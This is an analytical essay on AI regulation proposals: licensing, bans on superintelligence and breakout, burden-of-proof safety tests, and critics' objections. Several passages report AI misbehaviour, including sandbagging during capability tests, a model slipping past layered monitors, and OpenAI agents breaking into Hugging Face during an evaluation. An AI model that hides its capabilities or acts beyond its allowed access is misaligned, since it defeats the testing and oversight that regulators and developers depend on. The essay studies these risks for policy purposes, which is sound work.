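The regulator would issue three kinds of licence and enforce four prohibitions:

| Clause | What it applies to | What it requires or forbids | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | A plan for reducing risks, with shutdown procedures | No fixed limit; the regulator judges the plan |
| Compute licence | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers' identities | Supervision of a resource, with no ceiling |
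| Application licence | Applications built on a licensed model | A declaration of purposes and sectors | Task bound |
| No superintelligent AIs | All AI | AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Cap on general ability |
| No unbounded AIs | All AI | AI without a safety case for its dangerous capabilities | Burden of proof, with a task bound on dangerous work |
| No environmental breakout | All AI | Escape, and outside access that the regulator considers unsafe | Resource bound |
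| No AIs improving AIs | All AI | Improving or developing other AI systems | Task bound |

The training licence has a threshold a hundred times lower than Aguirre's cap, but crossing it only triggers supervision. A developer whose plan satisfied the regulator could still train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP or more, as long as it broke none of the prohibitions.

The compute licence starts at a very low level, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which equals about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips by Aguirre's conversion. A site running at that speed would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would therefore know about every site that could finish such a run faster, and a developer would have to combine many small sites to avoid notice. But the licence would also cover many modest clusters whose owners have no plans to train a large model.

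Only the application licence requires developers to list what a system is for. In a footnote, ControlAI explains that some leaders in Congress wanted to regulate AI sector by sector, and that the application licence would let them do so without opening a loophole for general-purpose models. The brief for other governments includes the same three licences but doesn't require developers to declare purposes or sectors. ControlAI may have added this requirement mainly to suit American politics, and its plan for stopping dangerous AI does not seem to depend on it.

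The letter's main resource bound is its prohibition on breakout. An AI system may not access external systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the degree or scope of access unsafe by design. A regulator could use this to forbid an agent that signs in to websites for its owner, even if the owner had agreed. None of the four prohibitions limits money or running time. ControlAI mentions unauthorised replication as an example of a dangerous capability that the regulator would prohibit, but does not give it a separate clause.

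The ban on superintelligence is the only outright cap on general ability, and no safety case can lift it. Only the ban on unbounded AI could stop an AGI that matched human ability without exceeding it. ControlAI has since put more weight on prohibiting superintelligence by name. It did so in a bill it drafted for Britain, and Leahy and Alfour urge the same prohibition in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, published on ControlAI's website.

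### A chatbot under the rules

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sell it as a general chatbot in the United States, under the rules in the letter. It first needs a training licence. To get one, it must explain how it will manage the risks of the intended use and how it would shut the system down. A competent company can write such a plan, and the regulator's main difficulty is judging it before the model exists.

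The company then applies for an application licence. It could declare one narrow purpose, such as answering customers' questions about their bank accounts, and name finance as the sector. If the regulator has already licensed a similar assistant, approval may be automatic. But the same model can also write poems and discuss drug doses. ControlAI does not specify whether the company must prevent these other uses or only avoid selling the chatbot for them. If it only has to avoid selling the chatbot for them, the declaration limits the company's business and leaves the model as general as before.

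The company could also declare that the chatbot gives general assistance in every sector, since the letter sets no maximum number of purposes. ControlAI would still require any approvals that apply in particular sectors, so the company might need one for medical advice and another for financial advice. It could avoid some of this work by making the chatbot decline medical questions. The application licence would make it slow and expensive to offer a general chatbot, but would not forbid it.

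The ban on unbounded AI is the harder test. One capability of concern is helping a user to make a biological weapon, and the company needs a safety case for it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, sorts the possible arguments into four categories, which would work as follows for the chatbot:

- Inability: the model could not give dangerous help in any realistic setting. The company would have experts try to get such help with all safeguards switched off.
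- Control: the model might be able to help, but safeguards around it prevent this. The company would have to show, for example, that a filter catches dangerous answers even when skilled attackers try to get past it.
- Trustworthiness: the model is capable of helping but consistently refuses. The company would need evidence that it also refuses when a request is disguised or unlike anything in the tests.
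- Deference: another AI system, which has itself earned trust, judges the chatbot safe. The regulator would first need good reason to trust that system.

The inability argument is hard to make for a model that can teach university biology, so the company would probably rely on its filter and the model's refusals. These fit the wording in ControlAI's brief because they are reasons why the AI won't use a capability it may have. They fit Miotti's engineering standard less well because they show how the finished model behaved in tests, not what the company knew about it beforehand. One regulator could therefore pass the chatbot and another fail it on the same evidence.

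Approval would not be final. If the company released a significantly more capable version, it would lose automatic approval and have to apply again. If it connected the chatbot to the web, the prohibition on breakout would become relevant. And if users discovered, a year after release, that the original, unchanged model could do something dangerous that the safety case had ruled out, the company would then be selling an unbounded system.

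### Found systems

Programmers often use software to improve other software, so a ban on AI that improves AI could be very broad. To narrow it, *A Narrow Path* introduced the term "found systems" for AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation. In a language model, for example, a procedure called gradient descent gradually adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions, so nobody has to write them by hand. The ban would apply when one found system improves another. Handwritten code could still optimise other handwritten code, and people could still improve AI themselves.

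Miotti said, for example, that the ban would stop OpenAI from having GPT-4 contribute considerably to the development of GPT-5, but would let it use AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 and let Nvidia use AI to design chips. Courts would settle the cases in between. Miotti acknowledged that such cases would come up immediately, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models in 2024 to speed up the engineers working on the next ones.

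When ControlAI announced the plan on an online forum, a short argument followed about how burdensome this ban would be. One reader thought the ban did not belong in a safety plan because it prevented few dangers that the other conditions did not cover, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. A co-author of the plan replied that the definition of found systems made the ban much less burdensome, because it covered a very small part of all AI activity and left most harmless software alone. The response was that the definition seemed to cover nearly all useful AI of the day, including ChatGPT, since gradient descent had produced its weights, in which case the policy was still fairly onerous.

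The critic was right that the definition also covers AlphaFold and the cancer scanner, because it depends on how developers made a system rather than on how limited the system is. But the policy does not ban found systems as such. OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT and would face the ban only if it used one model to improve another.

That would still be a heavy burden, because developers do this routinely. To make a chatbot helpful, they often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on protein structures that an earlier version of the network had predicted. On a literal reading, both are cases of one found system improving another, so the ban could forbid a method used to train AlphaFold 2, which Miotti cites as safely bounded. A regulator could avoid this by allowing systems to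 provide scores or training data while people directed the work, but it would then have to explain why a company could not use GPT-4 in the same way to help train GPT-5.

### The red-teaming sprint

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held a sprint to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined all six policies in the plan's first phase. According to the project summary in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, some definitions were vague, the policies on AI capabilities lacked technical soundness, the licensing system was inequitable, and there was no planning for rare, extreme events. The sprint's reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out its points about states having too little incentive to join the treaty and about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in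 a test.

Sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous capability during testing, is especially damaging to a ban on unbounded AI. The developer may present a safety case in good faith that rests on worthless test results. A cap on computation avoids this weakness because it does not depend on the model's behaviour.

*A Narrow Path* relies on regulators with adequate independence from politics, which another participant thought was unrealistic under China's system. Local officials might also protect a successful AI company from inspection, because their careers benefit from growth and investment. The participant cited China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspectors. A developer could also train several models below the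 licensing threshold and merge them into a more capable one. As China learned to make its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose by leaving the treaty.

This participant did not rule out a treaty. International inspectors already work alongside Chinese agencies in the civil nuclear industry, although those agencies sit within ministries led by the Communist Party. The participant suggested building on that model, emphasizing technical competence and verification, and rewarding compliant countries with access to advanced chips.

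Giftson recommended more drastic measures: oversight starting at chip manufacture, and a moratorium on developing general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. Giftson thought even these would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. Under ControlAI's ban, a developer that could already produce a convincing safety case for a general model could build it, whereas under the moratorium it would have to wait with everyone else.

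## The view that the rule is a safety test and not a ban

Supporters can present a bounded-operation rule as an ordinary safety test, because a developer can go ahead as soon as it passes. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors also need approval before use. People don't call those requirements bans, and a company that fails can come back with better evidence.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, both make versions of this argument. Tegmark wants developers to quantify the risk, while Russell wants them to prove that their systems will never do certain things.

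### Tegmark's case for tool AI

*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) argues against the United States and its allies racing China to build powerful AI. Tegmark expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so the winner would lose control too. He would rather go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards, with light rules for tools about as risky as hammers and strict ones for tools about as risky as fentanyl.

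Under this definition, AGI would become a tool once people could control it. Tegmark compares the resulting pause to the wait before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug. He wants approval to depend on numbers because other regulators already require them. By his figures, a jet engine must fail less than once in a million hours. The test for AGI would cover development as well as deployment, as tests do for biological research that could start a pandemic. Tegmark accepts that humanity may have to wait a couple of decades, and thinks tool AI would make the wait comfortable.

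Tegmark also expects the test to change what companies work on. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from late 2025, Tegmark estimated that the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety. Drug companies spend far more on trials because they can't sell a drug without them. If AI companies were in the same position, the first to show that it could control AGI would make a fortune.

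Tegmark's opponent, Dean Ball, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball objected that a ban on superintelligence needs a legal definition, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics. Tegmark answered that the law doesn't need to mention superintelligence. It would list unacceptable harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. A company that couldn't show this would be told to come back when it could.

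Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, not more than 100,000 in America as he said, and very few of them were American because the FDA had not approved the drug. The true history helps his case more, because the burden of proof first stopped the drug and later let it through for a limited use. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application because the evidence of safety was poor, before anyone had told her about birth defects. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it.

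### Whether today's models would pass Tegmark's test

Tegmark has not given a direct answer. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* commented that they couldn't see how anyone would build a confident quantitative guarantee for o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked whether governments should ban it. Tegmark replied to a different part of the comment.

Tegmark told a reader called Gordon that AI without a quantitative guarantee of controllability "wouldn't meet the safety standards and its release would be prohibited". Taken literally, this would have kept o1-preview and the general models that followed it off the market. Gordon replied that Tegmark had redefined tool AI as any controllable AI, including agents, so that his plan amounted to "build AI safely". The complaint is fair, because under Tegmark's definition nobody can tell whether a general assistant is a tool until it has been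 tested. Tegmark told another reader that reasonable standards would presumably ban "fully unrestricted superassistants" but allow more limited ones, though he did not say how limited they would have to be.

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark was more lenient. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. The models of 2025 could perhaps have met it because they were too weak to do so. Tegmark put GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI, by a definition he had helped write. Even Ball said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't worry much about the outcome, though he would not support such a law.

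Some of Tegmark's other statements sound less like a safety test. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports him arguing that governments should regulate AI like human cloning and bioweapons, and no evidence of safety would get a developer a licence for a bioweapon. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. A developer can work towards scientific consensus in a laboratory, but no safety case can supply public buy-in. Tegmark told Ball that the statement was deliberately vague, to build political will before experts drafted a law. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he was still asking for an "FDA for AI" in September 2026.

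### Russell's red lines

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that their systems are safe before release. But he considers "safe" too vague to be a legal requirement. Gu (2025) reports that he explained why in Hong Kong: general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that safety is hard to define for it. It is easier to list a few things that it must never do.

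These are behavioural red lines, which generally cover both harmful uses by people and harmful behaviour by a system acting on its own (World Economic Forum, *AI red lines*, 2025). Russell told the Senate that regulators should at minimum require proof that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information, or defame real people. If a system crossed a line, its provider would have to shut it down and withdraw it from the market immediately. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let the regulator switch it off.

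Russell does not claim that a system that stays within these lines is harmless. He values the requirement partly because, as a side effect, companies would have to pay for research on making AI predictable.

The statement's own evidence implies that the language models of 2023 would fail, though it never says so outright. It describes them as black boxes whose objectives nobody can determine. It also lists defamation of real people, one of the red lines, among the harms they were already causing. A regulator applying Russell's rule as written would have had to remove ChatGPT from the market. Newer models have crossed another red line. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR reported the following month.

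The red lines also vary a lot in difficulty. A developer can do much to prevent self-copying by controlling the network and hardware outside the model, so this red line works as a resource bound. Defamation depends on whether a statement about someone is true, so a proof that the model won't defame anyone would have to cover its accuracy about everyone it might mention. Classified information is awkward because a developer without security clearance doesn't know what is classified.

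Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for capabilities to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Russell restated his own position in reply, in The Guardian in September 2026, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised the reply in *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* ("Not to slow down but to certify", 2026). Russell compared Amodei's approach to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to have finished the tests by then. He argued that an aircraft should enter service only once it has passed every test and been certified, even if that takes more than a year. On this view, the rule is a test because nobody decides in advance how long AI should wait, but this also means that the wait has no upper limit.

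### Bounded AI

The case for a test is much stronger if useful systems can pass it. AlphaFold probably could, but it does only one job. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2025, proposes a more ambitious kind of system. Mateusz, who wrote it at the research group Convergence Analysis, asks what would still be worth trying if the world neither paused AI nor learned in time to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe.

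A Bounded AI could have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under certain constraints. Mateusz pictures each capability as one dimension of a space, so a system can be high on some dimensions and low on others. Danger comes from combinations of capabilities, so a system that knows a great deal of chemistry is less dangerous if it cannot manipulate people or break into computers. The developer therefore limits several dimensions at once instead of setting one ceiling on general ability. The aim is a "Goldilocks Zone", where a system is capable enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence but lacks the combination of abilities that would make it uncontrollable.

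One example is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It would need to understand the scientific literature, use it to guide a chemical search, and design and run tests on lab-grown cells or miniature organs. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program would check every experiment before the assistant ran it.

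For each system, the developer would specify how large its effects could be inside and outside the domain, and how easily people could interrupt those effects in each case. Less certain limits require stronger assurance that people can interrupt the effects. A regulator could use this specification as the declaration in a bounded-operation rule, and it would be more informative than a list of purposes.

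Mateusz offers little evidence that developers can separate capabilities in this way. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. These gaps were unintended results of training. They show that a model can have some abilities without others, but not that a developer can choose which abilities it lacks or keep the gaps open in the next model. Mateusz leaves open how long such gaps will last, and even whether the Goldilocks Zone exists.

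Another example is a software-engineering agent that should write and test programs but be unable to insert backdoors deliberately. This is difficult because a programmer who can find and fix security holes also knows how to make them. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the abilities that produce its benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage, and says that such domains are common. In these domains, a developer can't remove the dangerous ability without losing the useful one, and has to rely on supervision instead.

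A reader objected that other developers would build unbounded systems anyway. The reader argued that a world reasonable enough to settle for bounded AI would not be rushing ahead now, and that persuading the leading companies would not be enough because many others would soon be able to build powerful, unsafe AI. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available and widely used, so it might be possible, though not easy, to change that view. This is more a hope than a plan, and a bounded-operation rule would be a firmer answer in the countries that enforced it, since developers there could not legally sell unbounded systems.

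### A delay or a permanent ban

The rule delays AGI if developers can eventually demonstrate the limits of a general system. It bans AGI permanently if no such demonstration is possible, even if everyone who voted for it expected some company to pass. Legislators can't settle whether the rule is a delay or a ban by drafting it carefully, and they might not find out for a long time, because twenty years of failed applications would be consistent with both.

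They do control how much certainty the test demands. Ball pointed out in Shapira's debate that aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. They ask for positive statements about its parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, and about how the companies that make them manage risk. Tegmark agreed, and said that the government ultimately wants a figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. A test that demanded certainty would permanently ban aircraft as well as AGI, whereas a numerical limit is at least possible to meet. Russell's wording is less clear on this, because he asks for "proofs" and describes the unsolved problem as ensuring "with absolute certainty" that AGI stays safe. A law that required absolute certainty would be a permanent ban.

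Developers may be a long way from meeting even a numerical limit. Tegmark said in the debate that he and three graduate students had calculated how often people would lose control of superintelligence under the most popular method, in which AI systems help to supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, the method failed 92% of the time. This suggests that the first developer to pass would need a new idea, though the calculation covers only one method in the hardest case and doesn't show that the problem is insoluble.

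### How far the comparison with other industries holds

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines do not all require the same kind of evidence, so the effect of an AI law would depend heavily on which of them it copied.

Nuclear reactors are the strictest model. Tegmark said in the debate that before a company may start building one, it must calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that the risk is below one in 10,000 years. In *The Hopium Wars* he had given a limit a hundred times stricter. Nobody can check either figure by running a reactor for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose the main power supply fails once in ten years, and each of two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three systems fail together about once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year).

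A neural network consists of billions of numbers without individual failure rates, so engineers can't calculate a failure rate for the whole from its parts. One reader of Tegmark's essay compared scoring an AI's trustworthiness to giving your uncle an honesty coefficient. Developers can, however, add separate safeguards around a model and measure how often each one fails. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a former OpenAI safety lead's call for "layers of redundancy" in frontier releases. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would still work only if the layers failed independently, and a model clever enough to get past one monitor might get past the next in the same way.

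Drug approval is a more lenient model. The FDA approves some drugs that nobody fully understands, so a black box could be approved too. It also weighs benefits against harms, which is why doctors can prescribe toxic chemotherapy drugs. Today's chatbots might well pass a test like this, since a company could measure the harms and benefits in a sample of users. But a drug trial is acceptable because a bad reaction hurts one patient and the doctors can stop. Tegmark argues that learning from mistakes no longer works when even one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs and plutonium research. For AGI, he therefore needs the reactor model, which neural networks fit worst.

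All three industries also had working products before they had the modern tests. Pilots had been flying for more than twenty years when the United States began to certify aircraft in 1927. American regulators licensed commercial reactors from the 1950s, but the first full study of the probability of a meltdown came out in 1975. Regulators could adjust their standards to products they already knew. Legislators writing a test for AGI would have no approved example to go by, and Ball worries that they would write mistaken assumptions into the law. He thinks this happened even at the FDA, where trials that measure average effects in large populations are a poor fit for treatments designed for one patient.

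Gene therapy was a new kind of medical product that eventually met the FDA's standard. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, a volunteer died in another trial in 1999, and the FDA did not approve a gene therapy until 2017. The standard delayed gene therapy rather than banning it, though someone could have called it a de facto ban at any point in those 27 years.

Researchers could keep working during those 27 years because the law let them treat volunteers while it forbade sales. Tegmark and ControlAI would apply the test to development too. Ball objects that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. If the law forbids that, the evidence has to come from theory or weaker systems, and a delay is more likely to become permanent. Legislators could instead license experiments in stages, like the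 biosafety levels that Tegmark cites for work on dangerous viruses, though Ball fears that this would give a monopoly to whichever group had permission. Aguirre's RT-3 tier is closer to the medical model, since it requires an approved safety plan before training but no guarantee of safety until deployment.

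## The objection that the rule bans general-purpose AI altogether

Some critics think a bounded-operation rule would permanently ban general-purpose AI. They believe nobody will ever show that a general system can't do harm, so the rule would forbid ordinary chatbots and coding assistants along with the AGI that worries the rule's supporters. They also expect the rule to give too much power to regulators and licensed companies, and to prevent many discoveries.

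### Computers, pens and language models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for both developing and deploying the most capable models. He points out that nobody can build a computer that can't be used to email a blackmail threat, or a pen that can't write one. A model that people can apply to nearly any problem can't be made incapable of misuse either. A company can restrict access to the model, as OpenAI did when it let the public use GPT-4 through a chat window but didn't release the model itself. But this limits only the service, so no developer could comply with a law that requires the model itself to be safe.

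Howard would instead regulate how AI is used. He argues that a model, a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. He wants rules for risky applications such as medicine, and would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also wants better protection for the equipment an attacker would need. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing every such printer would be hard, but much easier than restricting the world's computers.

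Dean Ball raised a version of this objection in the debate that Shapira hosted. Aviation regulators can check turbine blades, but Ball doesn't know what the equivalent evidence would be for systems that are "by their very nature extremely general". He thinks a regulator for such systems would have either a very narrow job or authority over almost everything, and that politics would push it towards the broader role. He worries that if union representatives and other interested groups voted on whether a model might eliminate jobs, they might block one that was good for society as a whole. He wouldn't fear a vote limited to whether the model would take over the world.

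Tegmark agreed that this could happen, but he treats whether to have standards and what they should require as separate questions. They are harder to separate in a legislature, because once a regulator can refuse a model, every group the model threatens has a reason to lobby for another ground for refusal.

The advocates have a better answer to Howard's comparison, because most of them don't ask developers to prove that a model can never be misused. Miotti and Tegmark want developers to rule out only a short list of serious dangers. A general model could pass that test and still help someone write a threatening letter. Howard's objection is much stronger against Russell's red lines, which include defamation, because almost any system that can write can produce defamatory text.

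A pen does nothing unless someone is holding it, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation did so without a malicious user telling them to. Howard could reply that running an evaluation is a use of the model. But then a law on uses would have to cover what companies do inside their own laboratories, which comes close to the regulation of development that he opposes.

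The Sanders–Casar bill has drawn a similar complaint, though it doesn't rely on a burden of proof. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Some people who favour regulation also think the bill covers too much. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says the United States needs an AI agency and may need a pause of several years, but he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and unilateral.

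### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball's alternative is to regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety depends on the software around a model, the people who guard it and the other models it is used with. They imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. A regulator that examined each separately might pass both, although running them together would be dangerous.

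Critics also doubt that a law can identify dangerous models by the computation used to train them. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with less computation than that. Models of this type also perform better when they have longer to think, and a training threshold does not count that computation. Aguirre's accounting does, but even a long train of thought adds almost nothing to a total of 10²⁷ FLOP.

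A law could refer to dangerous properties directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A burden-of-proof rule largely avoids this problem, because a developer that hasn't looked has no safety case to present.

Their own proposal would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. The regulator would look at how the company trains, guards, tests and uses its models, and at risks that a rule about models would miss, such as the theft of a powerful algorithm or sabotage by an employee. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Unlike most pills, an AI system can also become more dangerous after its release, for instance when attackers find a new way past its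 safeguards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject Howard's focus on uses. If training has made a model deceptive, its users can't be expected to notice, and it may deceive them. Rules on use can also be very broad. Under a bill that Texas considered in 2025, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad.

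In June 2026, according to SmarterX, Ball suggested that government-certified independent auditors do the supervision by checking each laboratory against its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework would pass easily. Ball has an interest in the outcome because he has joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

Regulating companies avoids a ban on general AI only if the duties are light. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open and accept that strict ones would be compatible with their approach, so legislators could still block general systems by imposing a bounded-operation rule on every company above the $1 billion threshold. With light duties, a company could build AGI if it followed the required procedures, and advocates of tool-only AI want to prevent AGI from being built. These advocates also think Ball's approach would take too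 long. Ball told Tegmark that standards for general models would develop gradually over the next decade or more and, when Tegmark asked, said that this might be after superintelligence.

### Who would hold the power

Howard worries more about the gap between people who have a powerful model and people who can only use a restricted service based on it. Employees of a licensed company could use the full model to build better ones, to outcompete everyone else or to shape what the public reads. Other companies, governments and criminals would try to steal it or train their own. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, which might make the board itself the most powerful group. Howard would rather make strong models open, so that the many people who want to protect society have the same tools as the few who want to harm it.

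Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that concentration in the AI market also makes society more fragile. If licensing leaves only a few models, a flaw in one affects everything built on it. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so it can withstand harm even when dangerous AI is widely available.

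Ball considers tyranny a worse prospect than losing a technological race to China. He described to Tegmark a state in which a small group controls the decisive tool of violence, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has very little control over its life. He thinks many forms of regulation, including licensing, make this more likely.

These arguments conflict with the claim that the rule bans general AI altogether. If no developer can pass, no licensed company gains a new model that everyone else lacks, and if some can, the rule isn't a ban. Both objections can hold only if the law exempts someone, such as a government research group, or lets companies keep using general models they have already built. The regulator gains power whether or not any developer passes.

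Aguirre answers in Keep the Future Human that AGI is itself the greatest threat to the distribution of power, because it can replace whole groups of people. Whoever controls it no longer needs their cooperation, and if nobody controls it, the AI holds the power. He therefore regards stopping AGI as the first step against concentration. He doubts that open models would do much, since free operating systems have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google, and users can strip the safety measures from an open model. He suggests other remedies:

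- public and non-profit AI developers;
- payment for the people whose data trains the models;
- a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends;
- AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

These might spread the benefits of tool AI, but none of them limits the regulator. Aguirre's enforcement plan also adds a new source of power, because whoever controls the licences in AI chips can switch a model off remotely.

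The US government showed in 2026 how it might use such power. According to HSF Kramer (2026), on 2 June the White House set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models that could last up to 30 days. Ten days later it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, with about 90 minutes' notice by Ball's account. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce, so it shut the models down for everyone, and Fable stayed offline for weeks. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a full release.

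The Center for Data Innovation argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once a release needs the government's permission. The events of June fit that prediction, but they happened without a licensing law. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the informal system may be worse. A regulator created by Congress would have to tie its decisions to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. On this evidence, a bounded-operation rule with published criteria would restrain the government more than the present arrangement. It would also apply to far more systems and refuse them by default.

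A rule that covered only release could worsen the gap that Howard fears. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom Encode quotes, points out that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. Blocking release would leave those risks in place and prolong the period when only the company has the model. This is a reason to prefer ControlAI's approach, which also covers development.

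### What the world would give up

Aguirre says that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that some of the most capable systems are narrow. He thinks human experts with good tools can do most of what people want from AGI. Physics and medicine already have such experts, and medical researchers would gain enormously from better instruments. He accepts that cures would come more slowly and calls this "a real cost".

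When he wrote this in March 2025, general models had made few major discoveries. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's general model, and said that Claude was far ahead by the end. Aguirre's plan would put systems like these in at least RT-3. They also come much closer to Ball's hypothetical example of a system that solves the great open problems of mathematics without taking over the world.

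Narrow systems also have an impressive record. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Tegmark expects self-driving cars to save more than a million lives a year, which would mean preventing nearly all of the roughly 1.2 million annual road deaths. Narrow AI has achieved less in mathematics, where it is still far from proving the Riemann hypothesis. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to write formal proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with the help of a companion system for geometry.

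This comparison doesn't establish what narrow AI could achieve, because companies have put far more money into general models. Mathematics may also be unusually suitable for a bounded tool. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the system that produced it, and a prover needs no bank account or access to email. Even if the 2026 results did require general AI, proving a theorem ten years later would do the public little harm. People would die if a cancer drug were delayed that long, but the evidence favoring general AI is weaker in drug development than in mathematics.

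The advocates' main reply is that humanity can still get the benefits by building AGI later, once someone can guarantee its safety. Aguirre says that "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. Over a long wait, this is true only if "almost everyone" includes future generations. About 62 million people die each year, so roughly 1.2 billion would die during the 20 years that ControlAI wants as a minimum. AGI would not have saved most of them, but they would miss any benefits it brought later.

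As a rough calculation, if AGI prevented half of all deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, then in each year of delay 31 million people would die whom AGI would have saved. That is about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, delay would still be worthwhile if each year reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

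In the debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Even if the takeover killed everyone, eliminating that risk would justify a delay of only about ten days. Tegmark put the chance of losing control, without regulation, at over 90%. If losing control meant extinction, eliminating that risk would justify a delay of more than two centuries. Their estimates are so far apart that they would disagree about waiting even if they agreed on what tools can achieve.

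Companies would bear a more immediate cost. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that AI laboratories have only a few months to profit from a new model before competitors catch up, so each week of delay cuts into the income that pays for their data centres. It is unclear how much of that income depends on generality, or whether developers would move abroad to keep it.

### Approval before development under US law

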